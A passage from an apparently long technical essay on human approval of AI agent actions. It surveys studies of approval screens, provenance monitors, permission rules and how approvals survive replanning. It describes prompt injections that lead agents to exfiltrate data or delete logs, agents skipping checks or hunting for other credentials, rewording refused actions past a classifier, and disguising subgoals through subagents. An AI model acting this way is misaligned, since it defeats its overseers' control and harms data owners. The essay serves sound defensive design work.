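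Seeing the call also led the models to refuse harmless requests. They refused none when they read the agent's description but 16% when they read the trusted page, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% to 39%. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test: the researchers had filled message bodies with dummy text such as `<report placeholder>`, which appeared on the trusted page but not in the description. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the dummy text, and without those the refusal rate would be about 2%. The flaw can't explain the high catch rate, which would still be 92% if every attack refusal that cited the dummy text counted as a miss.

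Removing the agent's own explanation from the trusted page changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any of the language models. But Kodathala and colleagues also simulated an approver who believes the agent whenever its explanation is on the screen. When the agent lied, attacks got past this approver 54% of the time, with or without the trusted fields, and removing the explanation cut that to 5%. The study has no data from people, so it can't show whether they act more like the language models or the simulated approver.

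### When every step looks harmless

In the email attack, the problem is visible in the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests where it isn't. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and give an outside auditor the totals but nothing else. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to save the raw invoice rows in a file called `report.csv`. The agent then requests permission to send the auditor that file. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name doesn't look suspicious, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user ruled out.

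Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because an approver can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. Another example is the agent that moves the audit logs into the cache before deleting them. A request to delete `/srv/cache/old-logs` sounds harmless to anyone who missed the move. Literal binding doesn't help, because the approved command is exactly the one that runs.

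The researchers designed an approval screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that shows the approver the connection. It quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact call. A statement of the combined consequence appears above the buttons. For this request, it begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The approver can open the recorded events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the request a violation, so the approver still has to judge whether it is one.

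To test the design, they recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave 20 of them each of four screens. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for 960 decisions in all:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Adds the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
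| Adds the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger: the same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, the ledger, only reorganised that information. It lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. The first two screens also left out the user's restriction, so someone who had written it an hour earlier might have done better with those screens than these volunteers did.

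The ledger seems to help least when a violation depends on a chain of several steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the ledger and the same number with the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress such a chain too much, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

Half the requests in this study were harmful, which probably kept people alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. A hundred decisions a day would also take about 55 minutes with the ledger, compared with 27 minutes with the short description.

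### Tracing where a file came from

The ledger's statement is useful only if it is true, so a monitor outside the agent's control works it out. The monitor records the agent's actual calls and keeps track of which files came from which. If the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading *z₁* to *zₖ*, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

*anc(z′) ⊇ anc(z₁) ∪ … ∪ anc(zₖ)*

This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. Ancestry alone isn't enough to decide the invoice case, because permitted totals also come from the raw rows, so the monitor also checks whether the way the agent produced the outgoing file complies with the user's restriction. It then classifies the request as allowed, a violation, or unknown if its records are incomplete.

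Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction. It raised an alert at 107 (89.2%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. The detection rate was 95.0% when the call itself revealed the violation and 86.2% for cumulative violations. The monitor also raised false alerts at 5 of 120 harmless points.

With the links between files removed, the monitor caught 60.0% of cumulative violations, and with no memory of earlier steps, it caught only 20.0%. Without the user's restriction, it caught 37.5%, and false alerts rose from 5 to 15. A general warning about sensitive data is therefore a poor substitute for the user's stated restriction.

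The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs with planted instructions, one agent carried out a forbidden action 52 times without the block and 6 times with it. For a second agent, the figures were 58 and 7. With the block, each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Both agents were small open models, and the monitor had a complete record of what they did. When part of that record was removed, the monitor caught only 63.8% of cumulative violations. Blocking every "unknown" then cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

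### The unit that changes and the unit a person understands

A complete list of changes can still be useless to the person reading it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi et al., 2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between the unit of change and the unit of understanding. If an agent fills 500 cells with the results of one lookup formula, the software registers 500 changes, but the user thinks of them as one operation and wants to know whether the formula is right. Highlighting all 500 cells leaves the user to work out the answer from the results.

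The researchers learned this partly from their own prototype, which highlighted every changed cell. Four of eight participants complained that they couldn't see the calculation behind the values. The next version, PISTA, works in steps and shows each step's formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. Sabouri and colleagues call this a semantic diff, a list of differences in meaning.

Sixteen people then did one task with PISTA and another with a plain version of the same agent. When they explained afterwards what the agent had done and why, they made more relevant points with PISTA, 4.38 on average compared with 2.94. But they completed about the same share of the work, 53% and 50%. Only six of the sixteen used the formula display, so the study supports working in steps more than it supports the semantic diff. One participant said that trusting PISTA more made thorough checking feel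 less necessary.

That participant's remark fits an earlier study, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), in which people supervised an agent that uses a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza and ended up with garlic puffs and fries as well. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket held only two. When the study then compared different summaries of an agent's work, people found the most errors with one organised around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

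Their final design set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The ledger's volunteers showed no such effect, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better than it did for people with the log. Both studies are small, so it's uncertain whether clearer summaries generally make people overconfident.

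On the build server, the command deletes 40,000 files, but the owner thinks in terms of "last year's build cache". A preview that used the owner's description would be easy to read, but in variation A it would leave out the one thing that matters, which is that `2025-fixtures` matches the pattern but isn't part of the cache. The preview could instead give the general rule and list the exceptions, such as "12 monthly directories, and one other created this afternoon". Code can do this if somebody has specified what a normal directory looks like.

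### Rules set in advance

Broad rules are already in terms people understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people can use them to limit an agent. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

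One group approved every action individually. For a second group, a model allowed some of the necessary actions and passed all other actions to the group, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. These rules limit the agent, like *L* in intent binding.

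People with rules stopped the fewest unnecessary actions, about 40%, compared with 53.9% for those with the model's help and 59.6% for those who approved each action. The difference between rules and approving each action remained significant after statistical correction, but the difference between rules and the model's help did not. All three groups reported feeling highly in control.

Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent requested approval, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead under the rules, a person had approved 133. When asked about an unnecessary action, people with rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Yan's study can't show why the rates differ, but part of the reason may be that the strictest people had chosen "never" and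 so didn't see those requests.

"Ask" was a sensible choice for someone who didn't know what the agent would try to do. Everybody understands "delete something", but they can't judge a deletion without knowing what the agent wants to delete. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where "never" would have blocked two unnecessary actions and no necessary ones.

The group that approved each action did far better than Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount, data or recipient, which may have helped. But the session was also much shorter, and more than a third of the requests went too far. Some refusals may have reflected personal taste. Thirty of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven approved a public post about the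 trip.

### Easy to check, hard to judge

People often find it hardest to judge what a program can check most easily. For the disk cleanup, a program can compare two digests almost instantly, but a digest means nothing to the owner. The program can compare two lists of 40,000 files nearly as easily, but the owner won't read them. The owner can understand the goal "Make room for tonight's build" in a second, but no program can test everything the owner takes it to include.

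Some approvals are short enough for a person to read and precise enough for a program to enforce, such as "Invoice 4711: pending → paid" or a $200 limit on a pair of shoes. They work because the action is small or the condition is a single number. Approvals for an agent that works through a whole repository or a shared disk are rarely this compact.

For larger tasks, a system has to show the person one description and enforce another, so the approval depends on whatever converts one into the other. If the agent does the conversion, it can leave out a blind-copied recipient. Trusted code can't be persuaded to do that, but it can still summarise the wrong thing, and a confident summary may discourage people from looking further. Hossain and colleagues say the next step should be to show people deliberately wrong summaries and measure how many they catch.

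## What an approval still covers after the agent replans

Even a careful approver has read only one version of the plan. When a command fails or the disk's contents change, the agent revises its remaining steps, and the runtime has to determine whether the old approval covers the new ones. That depends on what the agent changed and what the approval record specified.

### Rewordings, new routes and new subgoals

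The smallest revision is a reworded call, as in variation B, where another command deletes the same twelve directories.

A new route is a different set of steps to the same state. Suppose `rm` fails because a process is using the cache. The agent stops the process, deletes the twelve directories and restarts it. The disk ends up exactly as the preview showed, but if the process was a colleague's test run, the colleague has lost three hours of work.

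An agent with a new subgoal keeps the same goal but pursues it through a different change. In Variation C, for example, the agent gives up on the cache and deletes logs instead.

In variation A, a new directory appears but the agent's command stays the same. After an error, however, an agent will often list the directories again before trying anything else, and the new list will include `2025-fixtures`. If the agent then writes out all thirteen names, it has revised its command in variation A too.

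| Revision | Literal binding | Effect binding | Intent binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded call (variation B) | Refuses, unless both calls have the same canonical form | Permits | Permits |
| New route: stop the process, delete, restart it | Refuses | Permits, if the observation boundary covers only the disk | Permits, unless a limit forbids stopping processes |
| New list with thirteen names (variation A) | Refuses | Refuses | Permits, unless a limit covers the new directory |
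| New subgoal: delete the logs (variation C) | Refuses | Refuses | Permits, unless a limit covers the logs |

Under literal binding, an approval covers only the exact command. If the agent changes the command, it no longer matches the approved one, and the runtime requests approval again. This holds only if the runtime prevents other code from swapping the arguments when a paused run resumes.

The main advantage of effect binding is that the agent can take a new route to the approved effect, but it can miss harm done along the way. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check. The deployed software could well have been the same either way. In another, an agent got an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Searching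 changes nothing, so it would not appear in a list of changes. EffectMatch reduces this problem by tying each approved change set to the current state of the task, but a person still has to decide which parts of the route matter.

Under intent binding, an approval still applies after every revision of the plan, so it can end up permitting actions far from what the person had in mind. Suppose the agent can't delete the cache, so it starts compressing old logs. New logs arrive faster than it can compress them, so it stops the service that writes them. The service restarts itself, so the agent disables it. Every step served the goal of freeing space and no check failed, but the server no longer keeps logs.

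*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a stock-trading simulation in which every agent tested drifted from its goal to some degree. The paper's own framework uses language models to find faults in agents' work, and it scores goal fulfilment separately from plan adherence. Plan adherence compares the agent's actions with each planned or replanned step, so an agent that rewrites its plan and follows the new version can still get full marks. This is reasonable for debugging, but it would be a serious mistake to enforce an approval this way, because the runtime would be comparing the agent's actions with a plan that nobody had approved.

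### Fifty prompts or one

Suppose the cleanup grows into a job of 40 steps, and the agent revises 10 of them along the way. If the user approves each call separately, literal binding requires 50 prompts, 40 for the original steps and 10 for the revisions. Effect binding requires 44 if six of the revisions still produce the approved changes, because only the other four need new approval. Intent binding requires one prompt for the whole job.

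Revised steps can fail too. If every approved call has a chance *p* of needing a revision, including calls that are themselves revisions, the expected number of prompts for *n* steps is:

*n / (1 − p)*

For 40 steps and *p* = ¼, that is about 53.

Approving the original 40 calls as a single list would reduce the 50 prompts to 11. But the remaining ten are awkward because they arrive when something goes wrong, and the agent can't continue until somebody answers. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 23 seconds per decision when they saw exact arguments. At that rate, 50 prompts would take about 20 minutes of reading, spread over the whole job.

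People find ways to avoid reviewing repeated requests. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about how they review agents' plans. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". According to Anthropic, many Claude Code users who manually approve actions also set up blanket permissions for convenience, such as access to the whole shell or to any Python script.

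Such a rule covers much more than the revision that led to it. A user who is tired of approving rewordings of one deletion might allow every `rm` command under `/srv`, and so lose the check on new subgoals, which matters far more than the check on rewordings. Better canonical forms help by removing prompts that contain no new information for the user.

### Which conditions keep the rest of a plan valid

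Robotics researchers worked on a related problem long before agents had approval prompts. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes two programs that controlled a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS made the plans and PLANEX carried them out. Making a new plan after every action would have taken too much computation, so PLANEX needed a quick way to work out how much of the old plan was still usable.

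STRIPS describes an action by the facts it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. It stores a finished plan as a triangle table, with a row and a column for each action. Each column lists the facts that its action makes true and repeats them in the rows below until a later action makes them false. An extra column on the left holds facts from the starting state. In each row, STRIPS marks the facts that the row's action needs.

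For each step *i*, the table gives a kernel, which is the set of marked facts that step *i* or a later step needs and that none of those steps will supply in time. If all the facts in kernel *i* are true now, the plan should work from step *i* onwards.

Suppose the agent plans to pause the job that uses the cache, delete the twelve directories and restart the job. The kernels are:

| Position in the plan | What must be true |
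|---|---|
| Before step 1, pause the job | The job is running; the twelve directories exist |
| Before step 2, delete the directories | The job is paused; the twelve directories exist |
| Before step 3, restart the job | The job is paused; the disk is below 800 GB |
| Goal | The disk is below 800 GB; the job is running |

After each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the bottom row up and continues from the first one that is true. If a colleague has emptied the cache, the goal row is true and there is nothing left to do. If somebody restarts the job before the deletion, the top row is true and PLANEX pauses the job again. If no row is true, STRIPS makes a new plan. Fikes and colleagues note that a short detour back to the original plan is usually enough.

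This suggests that the runtime could ask the owner about only the detour and let the old approval cover the steps after it. Somebody would first have to add the facts that the owner relied on to the approval record, because a kernel contains only what the plan needs in order to work. In variation A, the owner relied on exactly twelve directories matching the pattern. When the thirteenth directory appears, every fact in the table stays true and `rm -r /srv/cache/2025-*` works as well as before. The runtime could check the added facts before each step and ask again when one is no longer true.

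PLANEX can also substitute one object for another. In an example from the paper, the robot plans to push a box to a window and climb on it, but finds another box already there. PLANEX continues without replanning because that box serves the same purpose. This is fine in a laboratory, where any box will do, but it causes the problem in variation C, where the logs on a shared disk serve the same purpose as the cache.

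### Counting what a revision changes

If no part of the old plan fits, the planner can repair it or start from scratch. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared the two in *Plan stability* (2006) and found that repair was more efficient and kept the new plan closer to the old one. They called this closeness "stability", a term they borrowed from control theory, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025).

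Saetti and Scala (2022), in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, give the measure as a formula. For an old plan *π* and a new plan *π′*, the distance is the number of actions dropped plus the number added:

*d(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|*

If the agent replaces ten of 40 steps with ten new ones, the distance between the old and new plans is 20, because ten steps were removed and ten added. Saetti and Scala point out that stability matters when people have already put considerable effort into validating a plan. Their method finds the workable plan closest to the original by giving the planner a penalty of one for each action it adds or abandons and no penalty for reusing an old action.

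They tested it on problems in which up to five random actions had disturbed the starting state. With one simple planner, repair solved 189 of 318 problems and planning from scratch solved 118. In a group of problems called Spider, the plans made from scratch differed from the original by 64 actions on average, and the repaired plans by fewer than two. But with a planner that accepts any workable plan instead of the best one, the repaired plans in another group were almost twice as far from the original as the plans made from scratch.

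These planners have an exact description of what every action does, which an agent typing shell commands lacks. A runtime can still compute the distance between two lists of calls, and "2 steps dropped, 3 added, 35 unchanged" would be much quicker to review than a new list of 38. But the count treats all actions alike, so replacing the cache deletion with the log deletion gives a distance of only 2. The formula also ignores order, so changing "back up, then delete" to "delete, then back up" gives a distance of 0.

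The anthropologist Lucy Suchman questioned whether plans determine actions. In her view, which Felder and colleagues adopt, a plan is a resource that people draw on while they act, and they have to work out the details as circumstances unfold. If they're right, an approved plan would always leave something open, and a departure from it wouldn't by itself show that the agent had done wrong. That makes it important to know how and how often agents depart from their plans.

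### How closely agents follow a plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, with four language models. The standard plan in SWE-agent's instructions has four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers compared eight settings, including no plan and plans with a phase removed, added or moved, and nothing enforced any of the plans.

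They scored each run on three measures:

- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out.
- Order compliance is the share of planned phases that it began in the right relative order.
- Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned and unplanned phases together.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three component scores. An agent that reads the code, patches it and stops completes two of the four phases, in the right order and with nothing extra. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall.

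The table gives average overall scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs. The first number in each cell is for runs that fixed the bug and the second for runs that didn't:

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, repeated every five steps | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| Without reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
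| Without validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| With existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| With a final summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| With the patch before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |

DeepSeek-R1's low scores partly reflect runs that ended because the model kept writing malformed tool calls. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug even when the plan left that step out. When the plan put the patch first, Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug before patching it. An approver therefore can't assume that the agent will skip a step the plan leaves out.

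Departures from the plan weren't always bad. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. In some runs without a plan, a model fixed bugs it had failed to fix with one, because the plan had led it to write a faulty test and then try to make it pass. But overall, every model fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more, which suggests that a plan loses influence as a run fills up with other text. On 31 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average.

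All four models are well behind the ones in today's coding agents, so the exact scores may be out of date. The measures also record which phases an agent went through, but not what it acted on in each. An agent that patched the wrong file at the right moment would score as fully compliant, even though an approver would care most about that kind of departure.

### Which commitments survived implementation

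Felder and colleagues looked at particular promises instead of phases. Their system, Waypoint, turns an agent's plan into a document that lists its assumptions, the evidence for each, the main decisions and the tests for whether each part is finished. Developers can comment on, edit or reject any part. Whatever they don't reject counts as accepted, because developers who had to confirm a long series of items might only learn to click through.

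Sixteen developers each planned one feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. They spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 in plan mode, and made 83 separate requests or comments, compared with 54. More of these concerned tests and evidence (20 compared with 6) or what the software should do (15 compared with 7). Seven of the 32 sessions contained no comments or requests. Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unattended, but they did no better with Waypoint on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

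The researchers then had the agents implement all 32 plans with nobody intervening, and traced 51 commitments that the developers themselves had added:

| | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments followed | 31 of 33 (94%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Mean implementation time | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Mean cost | $4.15 | $3.29 |

Waypoint changed the planning, the review and the implementation at once, so the comparison can't show which of its features helped. The two groups of commitments also differed in both kind and number, so the comparison can't show whether agents would have kept the same commitments better with Waypoint.

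The broken commitments are more informative than the percentages because in several of them the agent reached the same state by a new route. One developer noticed that the agent planned to edit 83 places in the code separately, and got it to plan a single shared module instead. The agent created the module, sent one of the 83 places through it and edited the rest separately across 34 files. Another plan ruled out a particular way of setting a list's sort order, but the agent used it anyway. Most of the other broken commitments were tests or checks that the agent never ran.

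All 32 implementations passed every test of what the feature should do. In one, the agent had stopped after the server-side work and left out the planned web and mobile changes, and the code failed a basic consistency check. The tests measured a result but missed how the agent reached it and some of the work it had left undone. Effect binding with a narrow observation boundary has the same limitation.

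### How much of a running plan agents replace

How much work it takes to ask for approval again depends on how many approved steps survive a revision. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this in *ControlScope*. They paused agents partway through a generated program and let a language model review what remained. In one condition, the reviewer could only keep the program. In another, it could also edit the next call's arguments, and in a third, it could also replace all the unfinished work.

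At one early point in a set of file tasks, 391 of 432 decisions left the program unchanged, 25 of them only because the reviewer's answer was malformed or the service failed. Another 18 edited arguments, and 23 cancelled the pending call and replaced the rest of the program with new code. That code may include some of the calls that were already queued, but the study doesn't report how many. The ten revisions in 40 steps used above are therefore still an assumption.

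Some agents replan far more often than that. In one file-organising run, the agent replaced its program 35 times and failed after using all 100 of its permitted calls. When the researchers kept the first replacement and left only ordinary planning in place, the task succeeded after 77 calls. If each replacement had required approval, the failed run would have interrupted the user 35 times.

Limiting how often an agent may replan would reduce approval prompts, but it could also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. On 20 tasks, the researchers protected each replacement plan from further review for its next five calls. The number of replacements fell from 40 to 30, and the number of successful tasks fell from 14 to 13. In the task that only the unprotected agent completed, it had switched to reading 300 files in one call, which the protected agent never did.

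A small edit to a program can also have a large effect. In another run, the reviewer kept the program but expanded the next call's list of files from 2 to 75, so the task took 11 calls instead of 25. This edit is simply efficient for a call that reads files, but in a deletion call it would remove 73 more files. A runtime therefore shouldn't treat an argument edit as minor just because the rest of the plan stays the same.

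### Replanning after a refusal

An agent may also replan after a refusal. When the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path rather than work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user to step in. Without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

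False alarms are tolerable when the agent can continue after a refusal, since it usually needs only one more attempt. At the published false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 ordinary calls before it reached 20 false refusals.

The allowance is more worrying when the agent keeps attempting something dangerous. The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% in three attempts and about 98% in 20. Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent has read why the last one failed. It may then choose something harmless or find a version of the same action that the classifier accepts.

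The scope of a refusal matters as much as the scope of an approval. Suppose the owner refuses `rm -r /srv/logs`. If the runtime records only that exact call, the agent can propose `find /srv/logs -delete`, and the runtime will treat it as a new request. Recording only the exact call therefore weakens refusals, even though it makes approvals safer. The runtime should record a refusal by its effect, here the loss of anything in `/srv/logs`, and apply it to every later call in the task. The agent could still propose deleting old packages, but it couldn't keep rewording the log deletion until the owner got tired of refusing and approved it.

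### Handing the revised plan to a subagent

Agents often pass part of a job to a subagent, another agent with its own conversation. There, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message. Anthropic points out that every task then looks fully authorised to a classifier that sees only the subagent's conversation.

Suppose the owner asks for the disk to be under 80% full. The main agent can't delete the cache, so it tells a subagent to "delete everything in `/srv/logs`". The classifier scrutinizes vague requests from users, but this instruction names the exact directory, so a subgoal the main agent came up with itself looks like an explicit order from the owner.

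Claude Code therefore checks the instruction when the main agent delegates the task, while the owner's words are still available, and can refuse the delegation. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case text in a file or web page redirected it. If something looks wrong, the main agent gets a warning along with the results. The warning may prevent the next mistake, but it won't restore the deleted logs.

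With a stored approval record, a runtime could pass the owner's original words and limits to the subagent unchanged, and mark the main agent's instruction as coming from an agent. It could give the subagent permission for part of the approved change set, but never for more than the main agent had. Subagents would have to share any limit on a total, because two subagents each allowed to delete 250 GB could together delete 500 GB under a 250 GB limit.

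### Which revisions need fresh approval

Felder and colleagues recommend asking again whenever a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change. Together with the other findings, this suggests a fairly specific set of rules:

| What changed | What the runtime should do |
|---|---|
| The wording, with the same canonical form | Run it |
| The wording or route, with the result inside approved bounds and easy to undo | Run it and record the change |
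| The route now skips a check, uses other credentials, sends data out or stops somebody else's work | Ask |
| The agent drops a backup, a test or another safeguard, or moves it after the step it protects | Ask |
| The target or subgoal is outside the approved bounds | Ask |
| A fact that the approver relied on is no longer true | Ask, even if the call is the same |
| Anything about a call that nobody can undo | Ask |
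| The new step has an effect that the person already refused | Block it until the person raises the matter again |
| The agent wants wider limits | Ask, and never let the agent change them itself |

A runtime can apply most of these rules by combining the three bindings. The person approves a goal with limits *L*, a set *B* of changes that the agent may make, and exact calls for the steps that can't be undone. The runtime then executes a step *a* in state *s* only if:

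- *L(s, a)* is true,
- *D(s, T(s, a)) ⊆ B*, and
- if nobody can undo *a*, it equals an approved call, and the facts recorded with that approval are still true.

The middle condition is looser than effect binding, which requires the changes to equal *Δ*. The agent may leave out some of the changes in *B*, so a partly finished job doesn't count as a violation. AP2 similarly uses an open mandate to limit the purchase and a closed one to fix the payment.

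For the disk, *B* might allow the agent to move the twelve cache directories, or the 180 GB of old packages in `/var/tmp`, into the holding area described earlier. Moving them back is easy, so the agent can revise these steps freely. Only the call that empties the holding area is irreversible, and the owner approves that call with a list of the area's contents.

In variation A, the runtime blocks the move of the thirteenth directory, and the agent can fix its command by naming the other twelve. In variation B, the runtime accepts the reworded command without a prompt. In variation C, it blocks any change to the logs, but the agent may remove the packages instead, which would free enough space on its own. The agent can't get around the block by first moving the logs into the cache, because that move is also outside *B*.

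Suppose three steps in the 40-step job are irreversible, one of the ten revisions affects an irreversible step, and another goes outside the bounds. The user then answers one prompt for the goal and bounds, three for the irreversible calls and two for the revisions. That makes six prompts, compared with 50 for literal binding and one for intent binding.

The holding area is on the same disk, so moving files into it frees no space until somebody empties it. If the owner approved only a list of cache files and the agent switches to the packages at 21:00, the agent needs a new approval before 22:00 or the build won't run. The owner could approve both lists in advance, but only if they think of the packages before the agent does.
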